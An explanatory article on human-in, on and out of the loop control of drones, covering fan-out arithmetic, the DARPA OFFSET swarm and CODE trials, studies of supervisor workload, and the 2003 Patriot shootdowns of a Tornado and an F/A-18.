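# Human-on-the-loop and fully autonomous control of military and commercial drones

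## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no person aboard. A pilot on the ground may fly it by radio, its software may fly it, or the two may share control. Drones range from toys that weigh less than half a pound to the US Air Force's Global Hawk, a reconnaissance jet with the wingspan of an airliner. Armed forces use them for surveillance and strikes. Companies, police forces and rescue services use them to inspect power lines, spray crops, film, find missing people and, increasingly, carry parcels.

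Engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe the control of a drone by saying whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop". With a human in the loop, the drone waits for a person's approval before it carries out a given act. With a human on the loop, the drone acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. With the human out of the loop, a fully autonomous drone carries out the act with no person supervising it or able to intervene in time.

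Much of the dispute over drones is about whether to remove human supervision. A supervisor must be paid, can watch only so many aircraft and needs a working radio link. Removing the supervisor also removes the last chance to catch an error, though whether a person could have caught it in time depends on the task. A person may have minutes to correct a bad route but no time to correct a wobble.

### The decision loop

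John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, studied the dogfights of the Korean War and concluded that pilots who decided faster and more accurately had the advantage. He broke the decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In *Understanding “The Loop”*, Marra and McNeil (2012) used these steps to explain drones to lawmakers, with the example of a drone over a busy highway. Its camera collects pictures of the cars (observe). Its software extracts the facts it needs from the pictures, such as a car's speed if the drone is looking for speeding, or its drift across the lanes if the drone is looking for drunk drivers (orient). The drone then chooses what to do, perhaps to follow the car or to wait and gather more information (decide), and does it (act). New pictures come in, and the cycle starts again.

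In a longer 2013 version of the essay, Marra and McNeil argued that people who debate whether humans are in, on or out of the loop are talking about Boyd's loop. That seems right for military usage. They quote a 2009 US Air Force plan that predicted people would move from being in the loop to being on it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Control engineers also use "loop" to mean the feedback circuit through which a controller measures what a machine is doing and corrects it, and writing about drones often conflates the two.

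Marra and McNeil estimate that a machine goes through the loop hundreds or thousands of times in a single mission. One cycle may end in a slight turn and another in disabling someone's car, so the claim that a human is in the loop means little unless it specifies which loop. It also matters which of the four steps the person controls. A drone may observe and orient by itself and leave only the decision to its operator. If the software mislabels a truck as a missile launcher and the operator approves a strike on that basis, the operator controls the decision but has almost no control over the orientation, where the mistake occurred.

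### One drone under three arrangements

Suppose a rescue service sends a drone up a valley to find a missing walker and drop a survival kit. Its thermal camera picks up a warm shape among the rocks.

With a human in the loop, the drone circles and transmits the picture, and it releases the kit only after someone at the base has looked at the picture and pressed a button. With a human on the loop, the drone transmits the same picture with a notice that it will release the kit in twenty seconds, and it does so unless the person at the base cancels. A fully autonomous drone releases the kit once the software's confidence passes a set level, and the rescue service finds out afterwards.

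All three versions can use the same aircraft, camera and most of the same software. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Marra and McNeil thought the choice between approval and veto was substantive, and cited legal scholarship on default rules, which suggests that the default itself may affect the outcome. With drones, the default may also matter because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency of people who work with a usually reliable machine to accept its output even when there is evidence against it. Under a veto system, accepting the output takes no effort.

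Supervision from on the loop depends on the time to intervene, which runs from when the supervisor learns what the drone is about to do until nobody can stop it. In the valley that is at most twenty seconds, which must cover the radio delay, turning to the right screen, and recognising that the warm shape is a sheep. A supervisor busy with another drone may not look until the time has run out. If a ridge blocks the radio (a lost link), the drone becomes fully autonomous in mid-flight, unless its designers have programmed it to hold on to the kit whenever the signal drops. This can happen without anyone having decided that the drone should fly unsupervised. Supervised and fully autonomous are therefore conditions rather than kinds of aircraft, and the same drone can pass between them in a second. All of this applies equally to a drone that carries a warhead.

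### Two definitions that conflict

The meanings given so far follow Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He set them out in the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume from the mid-2010s. Scharre also calls systems with a person in the loop "semiautonomous", meaning that the machine works for a while, stops, and waits for a person before it goes on. He calls systems with a person on the loop "human-supervised autonomous".

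Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), engineers at China's National University of Defense Technology, use the terms differently. Their *Survey on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Networks* gives "semi-autonomous" as another name for *on* the loop. The onboard computer keeps the aircraft steady and clear of obstacles, while a ground station may plan paths and assign tasks, and operators can adjust how the two share control. The definition does not require a human veto or, strictly, a human at all, since the ground station may be a high-performance computer.

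The same drone can fall into different categories under the two sets of definitions. If a drone flies itself to a point a person has chosen, then hovers until the person chooses another, Wang and colleagues would put the human on the loop, while Scharre would put the human in it. If a drone plans and flies its whole mission, with a person ready to step in in an emergency, Wang and colleagues would call it autonomous, while Scharre would say a human is on the loop. A manufacturer could truthfully describe one product either way, and the two descriptions would give buyers different ideas of what the operator can do.

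Wang and colleagues' scheme describes where the computing happens and how heavily a network of drones depends on its radio links, while Scharre's describes who can stop the machine. Anyone concerned with accidents or blame needs Scharre's scheme, which is also used to some extent in civil aviation. Mitchell Bannink, an airline pilot who heads drone operations at the University of Adelaide, told Marchbank in *The unseen hand* that on the loop means the software starts an action without prior approval while a human keeps oversight. He said most civil drone work was still in the loop, "one or 2 steps into the journey" away from it.

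### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine follows set rules, while an autonomous one chooses among actions. Marra and McNeil illustrate the difference with a robot that meets a boulder in the road. The simplest program has the robot stop and call its operator. A slightly more complex program has it turn left ninety degrees, advance five feet, turn right, and repeat if the boulder is still there. Both are automation, because anyone who reads the program can predict what the robot will do. A robot that examines the boulder and the ground on either side, compares several ways past and picks one is much closer to autonomy.

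There is no sharp line between the two, and Marra and McNeil propose to judge a machine by how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with surroundings its designers did not foresee, and how far it may change its own plan. An engineer sets the last of these, the machine's discretion, as a number in its program. In Marra and McNeil's example, a robot normally considers only moves with a 90% chance of success, but the only way forward is a jump with an 80% chance. A robot with little discretion stops and calls for help, while one with more discretion lowers its threshold and jumps.

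Marra and McNeil treat independence from the operator as part of autonomy, so in their account a more sophisticated machine tends also to be a less supervised one. Scharre separates the two, and his example of a land mine is persuasive. A mine has a mechanical switch and no intelligence, yet once someone has laid it and left, no person decides when it explodes, so the human is out of the loop. The same is true of a toaster, but the mine is alarming because of the job it does. Sophistication, supervision and the risk of the task can therefore vary independently. For example, a drone may compare ten thousand routes and still need a person's permission to take one.

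Scharre's separation of human control from machine intelligence is safer to reason with. Merging the two encourages people to think that a smart enough machine should be allowed to operate without human control, or that a crude one cannot be fully autonomous. A system is "fully autonomous" when no one can step in, however simple or sophisticated its software is.

### Three levels of work in one flight

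Flying a mission involves three nested jobs. The innermost is flight control, which keeps the aircraft in the air and steady with corrections many times a second. The next is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and staying out of forbidden airspace. The outermost is managing the mission and payload, which means deciding where to point the camera, interpreting the picture, and choosing whether to deliver, drop or fire. A person or machine must also monitor the fuel, engine and radio throughout.

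Each outer job depends on the ones inside it, since a drone that cannot stay up cannot navigate. Flying by hand also takes so much of the operator's attention that little remains for the route and less for the camera. Overloaded operators who neglected the inner job of flying have crashed many Predators, the US military's early armed drones.

The rescue drone can use all three arrangements at once. Its flight control is fully autonomous, because the autopilot corrects for gusts long before a person could approve or forbid the correction. Its navigation has a human on the loop, because the software lays out the search pattern while a supervisor watches the map and can send the drone elsewhere. Its payload has a human in the loop, because the drone can't release the kit until a person approves. The question of whether this drone is autonomous therefore has no good answer. Williams and Scharre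 make the same point with a self-driving car, which finds its own way to a destination that the passenger picks, and Scharre calls it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task.

People have mostly handed over the innermost jobs first, though habit has affected the pace as much as technology has. Around 2015, Scharre observed, a hobby drone that cost under $1,000 had more autonomy than the Reaper, the Predator's much larger successor. The hobby drone could take off, land, follow a route and trail a moving object by itself, while the military still preferred to have pilots fly its aircraft remotely. People have been slowest to hand over the outermost job. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) found that in August 2026 American military drones were improving but still needed a good deal of involvement from their pilots.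 Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, attributed much of the delay to culture, procurement and industry as well as to technical limits.

### More aircraft than people to fly them

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 424,516 active commercial drones of up to 55 pounds at the end of 2025, about 24,000 more than a year earlier. It used a survey to estimate the recreational fleet at about 1.6 million, because hobbyists do not have to register each aircraft. There were a little over 8,000 heavier drones, but the agency expects 55,509 by the end of 2030. The FAA's public tally, *Drones by the Numbers* (2025), shows a higher commercial figure of 453,635 registrations in November 2025, so figures from the two sources should not be mixed.

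An FAA official said there were 38 million flights in US airspace in 2024, more than 16 million of them commercial, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Leaders Tell XPONENTIAL 2026*. DroneDJ reported that AirData, which logs flights for drone operators around the world, had recorded over 65 million by August 2026 and was adding about a million a month.

Steckler writes that cheap, semi-autonomous drones are reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes, claimed by Iran or militias it backs, that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites holding American equipment. The United States would struggle to respond with large numbers of its own drones. Steckler argues that building autonomous drones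 in bulk would require a huge expansion of manufacturing and substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes do not yet exist. The FAA estimates that China holds roughly 90% of the world market for commercial drones.

American civil aviation has so far had enough drone pilots. At the end of 2025 there were 493,396 certified remote pilots, or 1.16 for every active commercial drone. The FAA assumes the same ratio in its forecast for 2030, with about 628,600 pilots for 540,845 aircraft. But the forecast leaves out the effect of any rule not yet in force, and the ratio works today because most drones are idle most of the time. The average active commercial operator in the agency's survey made 206 commercial flights in 2025 at about 24 minutes each, or about 80 hours in total.

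*Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (Gunn, 2026) reports that Amazon is extending drone delivery to nearly 500 American cities. A delivery drone that operates twelve hours a day, every day, needs 4,380 pilot hours a year if someone must fly it the whole time. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, so each drone would need two or three pilots, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 2,400, which no parcel service could pay for. By the same calculation, a Predator with a crew of two would need about ten people to stay on station around the clock. An army that wants a hundred drones over one target has a harder problem, because it needs a hundred pilots at the same moment, each with a radio channel that the enemy has not jammed.

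The obvious remedy is to have one person supervise as many drones as they can manage without neglecting any, a number engineers call fan-out. But if that person must approve every act, aircraft soon have to wait for approval, so growing fleets push operators from in the loop to on the loop. Operators can then drift out of the loop without anyone choosing it, because the more drones a supervisor has, the less likely they are to be watching the right one when it errs.

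### What engineers and policymakers have to settle

Engineers must first decide what the supervisor sees. A remote pilot does not feel turbulence or smell smoke, as the human-factors researcher Alan Hobbs pointed out to Marchbank. People are also poor at watching automation when little is happening, and emergencies startle them. Hobbs questioned the comfortable chairs and soft lighting of many control stations. If the supervisor has a veto, the display must also show what the drone is about to do, early enough for the supervisor to stop it.

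The fallback is what the drone does when the link, the software or an engine fails. Good design can give the operator more time. Cameron Devries of the manufacturer Textron described to Marchbank a system that responds to engine failure by cutting the electrical load and turning for home while the operator is still reading the warning. A fallback can also fail if the operator uses it only partly. On 6 August 2021, a Global Hawk had been flying for 14 hours when its ground workstation froze. The aircraft had a program for returning to base by itself, but the remote pilot did not cut the link to the ground, and the aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Air Force investigators concluded that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

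The options for an armed drone that loses its communications link range from flying home, to striking fixed targets that a commander approved beforehand, to hunting for mobile targets and shooting back if attacked (Williams and Scharre). Someone must choose one before take-off.

Engineers must also limit where, how high and when the drone may operate, what kinds of action it may take, and how confident the software must be before it proceeds. Scharre called machine intelligence "brittle", meaning that it works well in the conditions it was built for and is apt to fail badly outside them. Software has improved greatly since he wrote, but limits are still useful because they keep the drone to conditions in which someone has tested it.

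Marra and McNeil suggested that a law might let a drone complete by itself any loop that ends in moving through empty airspace, but require human approval or a human veto for loops that end in an encounter with people. Rules could also restrict a single step, such as where a drone may observe and for how long, though Marra and McNeil recognized that a drone that has observed for less time may make worse decisions. In the United States, the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes a move from case-by-case waivers to one general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody on the ground watches the drone directly.

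The same document presents automation as a way to rely less on individual decisions, but somebody must still answer for the results. One solution in Marra and McNeil is to permit highly autonomous machines as long as a named human takes responsibility for their errors. This is simple in principle but unfair if that person had only four seconds to act and a confusing screen. Scharre wrote that when a weapon selects its own targets, control over that choice, and with it responsibility, passes from the soldier to the engineers and testers who set the target specifications in advance. A law that applies only to the person at the console will then assign responsibility to the wrong person or to nobody.

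Finally, policymakers must say what proof of safety they will accept before removing the human supervisor. Scharre expected the public to focus on the few crashes that a human would have avoided, even where the machine did better overall, so regulators have to decide whether to judge a system by its average performance or its worst case. Steckler warned the Pentagon against making deep cuts to its testing capacity for the sake of speed. A fleet's clean record under supervision is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the software and its supervisors are safe together. To learn how the software would do alone, someone has to count the times a supervisor stepped in and work out what would have happened otherwise.

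## One person supervising a hundred robots: the DARPA swarm trials

In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, began a programme called OFFSET, for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics. It aimed to give small infantry units swarms of 250 or more small drones and ground robots for missions in cities, according to DARPA's web page for the programme, *OFFSET*. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a swarm, and DARPA held six increasingly difficult field experiments. The last took place in November 2021 at an Army urban-combat training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. The two swarms there had more than 300 robots combined, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

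In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who commanded the Raytheon team's swarm at Fort Campbell and concluded that the answer was yes. All three worked for organisations on that team, so they were assessing a system their colleagues had built.

### What the commander could order

The robots were four kinds of small drone and a ground rover, all cheap commercial models costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The commander worked in an upstairs room of a cinder-block building, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the site as a model on a table.

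Before each mission the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also issue "tactics", such as watching a building from outside, cordoning it off, exploring its interior, stopping, or returning to the launch area. Software picked nearby robots with the right camera or payload, and each robot planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

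The commander was therefore on the loop for flying, navigation and part of the payload's work. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood for bombs, enemies, civilians and pieces of intelligence. A robot's camera read the tag, the software looked up its meaning, and the robot responded, in some cases by sending a Bluetooth signal that "neutralised" the enemy. Recognising a printed tag is far easier than recognising a gunman in a window. Adams and colleagues accept that a system with more recognition errors might give its commander more work.

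The figure of a hundred robots per commander includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the commander had 81 drones and 10 rovers ready and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, which appeared on the commander's display just as real ones did, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. On 17 November a commander had more than 100 vehicles under orders at once, all of them simulated. The team deployed its largest physical swarm, 140 robots, on the last afternoon, when two commanders shared the work.

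### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a meter on the table recorded noise. Neural networks turned 30-second stretches of these data into component scores, and every five seconds the algorithm combined them into one score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each component, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7.

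Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1%) indicated overload, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2%, which is apparently the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones. Eight of the twelve shifts included some overload.

The overload came in bunches, which the average does not show. In the 35 minutes when the visitors were watching, the commander was in overload for 16.2% of the estimates. Later in that shift, the commander was overloaded for 3 minutes 35 seconds without a break while trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which were out of action and which drones needed new batteries. The longest spell, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day, when the team was restarting the system after network failures and had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. Workload on these two days seems to have depended at least as much on how much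 was going wrong as on the size of the swarm.

These percentages are rough. Commanders could not wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. That estimate could not rise when the display became crowded, yet one commander rated vision the largest part of the job, at 35%. The noise meter failed on every shift, and the researchers replaced the bad readings with random values from the range of the good ones. Stress, by contrast, raised the workload estimate, because it increases heart and breathing rates, which the algorithm partly counted as physical effort. The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3.1%. A high score also doesn't mean that the commander made a mistake, because people can often work well under a heavy load for a while.

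### The arithmetic of fan-out

A simple formula gives a supervisor's fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its supervisor looks away. The robot then needs attention for an interaction time (IT), which they call interaction effort because much of it is thinking. One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the supervisor is busy for IT of it, so each robot uses up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of one person's attention. The number of robots that exactly fills that person's time is the inverse:

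FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, its supervisor can spend 10 seconds on each of six others before returning to it. Fan-out is therefore 60/10 + 1 = 7 drones.

This assumes that the supervisor turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice the drone waits, because the supervisor has not noticed it, or has noticed but does not yet understand why it has stopped. A common correction adds this waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

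FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, fan-out falls to 60/(10 + 10) + 1 = 4. This correction is exact when the waiting takes up the supervisor's time, such as when they are studying a screen to understand what has happened. If a drone is only queueing behind others, the supervisor is already busy with those, and the formula double-counts some of that time. Four is then a cautious estimate, which is appropriate for drones that cannot safely wait.

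Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged other limits. A task may need fewer robots than one person can supervise, since sending seven robots after two targets is pointless, and robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. The supervisor must remember what each robot is doing, so interaction time grows with the fleet. A supervisor who distrusts a robot will check on it sooner, which shortens its neglect time even though the robot has not changed. An engineer can also lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, but that does not help if the robot needs to be fast.

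Olsen and Wood developed the formula further in *Fan-out*. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in their tests with simulated robots on a search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The OFFSET commanders reached a hundred mostly by giving orders to groups. The plan that launched the swarm on 16 November contained eight tactics, each occupying many robots. A commander who spent ten seconds on each of 74 robots would need more than twelve minutes to reach them all, and the drones' batteries lasted only ten to twenty minutes.

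The commanders' accounts support this reading. One said that when they could not rely on the software to choose robots and had to pick them one by one, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything else. Their workload depended on how many groups they had to think about at the same time, and a failure inside a group could force them to manage its robots individually again.

### When several drones need help at once

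The formula's most serious omission is simultaneous emergencies. Because it uses averages, a supervisor with time to spare on average may still face two drones in trouble at once. In the example above, each drone needs attention one seventh of the time. If those periods occur randomly and independently, two or more of seven drones will need attention at once about 26% of the time. With four drones, the figure is about 10%.

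*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning manual tasks, estimates from measurements of one robot that ten would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time on average, depending on the task. The paper cautions that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times", and proposes pausing the robot that is waiting for help as a remedy. A rover can usually stop and wait, but a drone in a high wind, or one with two minutes of battery left, may not be able to.

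Emergencies are also often linked, because one cause can affect the whole fleet. On 17 November at Fort Campbell, gusts reached 28 miles an hour, the strongest the team had ever flown in. At 13:31 the commander launched a plan with 81 physical robots and 30 simulated ones, but the display was not receiving their positions. Almost at once, drones of the oldest model began to fall. The commander restored the data link and at 13:37 began ordering the rest of that model home, while colleagues pressed for the order. For those six minutes the commander was nominally on the loop but had no usable way to intervene. Neglect time had dropped to almost zero for every drone of that model at once, and the formula gives a fan-out of one when neglect time is zero.

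Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, planned for this problem in a simulation where one operator supervised a dozen drones guarding an airbase. They defined four levels of workload, from a routine patrol with no operator commands to an intrusion that sets off several alarms within a few minutes. At the highest level, drones leave their patrols to chase intruders and the operator focuses on the chase, so both watch most of the base less closely. A staffing level that suits a routine patrol may therefore be far too low for an intrusion.

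### CODE: carrying on without the commander

A second DARPA programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), dealt with larger aircraft and enemy radio jamming. DARPA's *CODE* describes aircraft that assess their situation together and recommend joint actions to one mission supervisor, who approves or rejects them. This puts a human in the loop for the group's main decisions while the radio works.

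DARPA tested the CODE software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In the 2018 trials, a commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft, and the testers then cut off communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft searched for targets and attacked them in simulation, including some that appeared without warning behind simulated air defences. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan "without live human direction". In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real Tigershark drones flew four runs with up to 14 virtual ones. Scott Wierzbanowski, the programme manager, said that existing procedures needed at least one operator per drone, while CODE let one operator command several (DARPA, 2019). Earlier drones that lost contact had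 reverted to their last programmed mission, but the CODE aircraft could share information and change their plan.

The trials demonstrated human supervision until the link failed and full autonomy after that. They did not show that one person can supervise a group of aircraft through jamming, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of this. By the fan-out formula, an aircraft that nobody can reach looks very efficient because it takes none of the supervisor's time. But neglect time includes only time when the aircraft performs acceptably, and DARPA's announcements give no figures for targets missed or wrongly attacked. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft for which DARPA intended the software, and faster aircraft would leave less time for a correction even with a working radio.

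### What a supervisor can take in

When the link works, the supervisor has to understand what several drones are doing and why. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), using a search-and-rescue system in which drones act first and then display their reasons. For example, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower and notifies the supervisor.

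In a design exercise, 26 students in a drone software course watched recordings of simulated missions and wrote down what they thought was happening. Some recordings contained mistakes, such as a drone that mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them, even though their only job was to watch.

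Agrawal and Cleland-Huang responded by putting the relevant video frames beside each explanation, so that the supervisor could check it, and by showing a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. They then tested their designs with novice and expert operators, and advised designers to prefer icons to text, leave out operational details and give priority to events that could endanger the mission. Hiding explanations when confidence is high demands less of the supervisor's attention, but it is risky because a drone could mistake a ball for a person with high confidence. The supervisor would then get no detailed explanation when they most needed to disagree, and automation bias would make disagreement even less likely.

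Supervisors also need a manageable way to step in. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) distinguishes between giving a drone information, giving it a direct command and changing its permissions. A supervisor who doubts a drone's computer vision in fog might withdraw its permission to follow people without confirmation. This is safer, but the drone will then stop for confirmation more often, so the supervisor can look after fewer others.

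Two studies from 2026 tested larger groups. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that displayed a miniature city and asked them to supervise simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. During the task, the researchers asked the pilots what was going on around them, a standard test of awareness. The pilots could control and supervise five to ten drones and still keep track of the situation. With more, they switched to reacting to alerts. That may be good enough for building inspections, but a supervisor who waits for alerts will catch only the errors that the software can detect.

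Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how people cope when a swarm grows or shrinks. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 moving drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the effort from 1 to 7. Changes of two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, though people tended to report more effort after a small decrease than after no change. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real supervisors do not have to spot a missing drone themselves, since software can flag it. Still, swarms do change size abruptly when drones fail or a new wave takes off, and few staffing rules would account for that.

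Training matters too, though the evidence is thin. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, compared an interface for supervising a drone with one closer to piloting it remotely. Operators with the supervisory interface tended to complete the task more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the study's statistical models of operator behavior, people who had trained in both modes were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than those trained only as supervisors. If that holds up, it is a problem for designs like FleetScape, which rely on the supervisor to decide when to take the controls of one drone while the rest carry on.

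### Giving orders in ordinary language

Shorter interactions can raise fan-out. Saget and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a single spoken phrase might replace more than twenty manual actions, and language models have made such interfaces much easier to build. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by the company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Its language models translate a person's intent into a formal internal language and help people review evidence, but they make no consequential decisions. A separate set of fixed rules can block an action before it happens. The simulations show how many aircraft the software can coordinate, but give little indication of how many a person could follow.

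By the fan-out formula, a spoken order that cuts interaction time from 10 seconds to 5 raises fan-out in the earlier example from 7 to 13. If the supervisor then spends 5 seconds checking that the software understood, fan-out falls back to 7. Saget and colleagues had already identified the danger of skipping this check, tempting as that is. A machine that fails to understand an order can ask again, but one that misunderstands it carries on with the wrong interpretation. When the order is to a group, one misunderstanding can send thirty drones to the wrong side of a river.

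### From managing a swarm to answering for it

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that delivering goods by drone at scale makes business sense but will require one person "to be responsible" for many aircraft. The OFFSET result makes this more plausible because it shows a trained person can direct a large swarm for hours without being overloaded most of the time. But the trial tested only whether a person can direct a swarm, which is different from being responsible for it.

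One person gave the orders, but many people ran the swarm. Safety spotters stood in the field, others changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived "neutralised" drones. A colleague ran the software that assigned the robots, and another told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. A second account of OFFSET, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes five separate human roles, including a swarm commander who set objectives and a swarm operator who directly commanded the swarm. The ratio of a hundred robots to one person counts only the person giving orders, not everyone needed to run the swarm. Approved ratios of drones to people in commercial fleets need to be checked for the same omission.

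The two commanders had both helped develop the system, had been with the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results therefore don't show whether an ordinary soldier or depot employee could do as well after enough practice.

Adams and colleagues' main results concern the commander's workload. They did not count how often a robot was about to do something wrong, how often the commander noticed, or how often the commander stopped it in time. A low workload score can be a bad sign, because a commander may feel comfortable only because errors are going unnoticed. One commander recalled a period when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old and the team kept issuing orders anyway: "We were flying blind." The same commander described picking simulated drones one at a time out of a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that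 a mistake could endanger the safety crew. If a drone had hurt someone that day, the commander would have been the obvious person to blame, though the main cause would have been software that could not reliably tell real drones from simulated ones.

A trial could plant errors, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did with the ball, to test directly whether a supervisor has a fair chance to prevent them. The errors would come at moments the supervisor could not predict, sometimes several at once. The trial would then measure the share of errors the supervisor caught in time for each fleet size.

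## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twice in less than two weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system reported an incoming missile where there was none, and the people supervising it believed the report. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The crews of Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, supervise software that can classify a target and fire at it, which is the job at the centre of the argument over armed drones. The British government, a Pentagon advisory board and an Army psychologist all published findings on how that supervision failed. The arrangement is still common. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Patriot with the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system as weapons that can, under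 defined conditions, engage a target without a person triggering each shot. Armed forces now use such weapons against drones as well as missiles.

### Two firing modes

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In Scharre's terms, however, a person who can only override is on the loop.

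Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and other traffic, where misidentification is much more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but in the 1991 Gulf War they switched it on against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything slower. The Army was very pleased with the results, and it then reduced the crews' experience and training. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned of trouble but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

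### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

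The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and its lack of an IFF reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure could have disabled that mode too.

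The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was isolated from its headquarters, not that the software fired alone. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, so a human was in the loop. The crew controlled the decision, but the software had already done the orienting, as in the example of the truck that a drone mislabels as a missile launcher.

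*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry put more weight on the rules themselves and on training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

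### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

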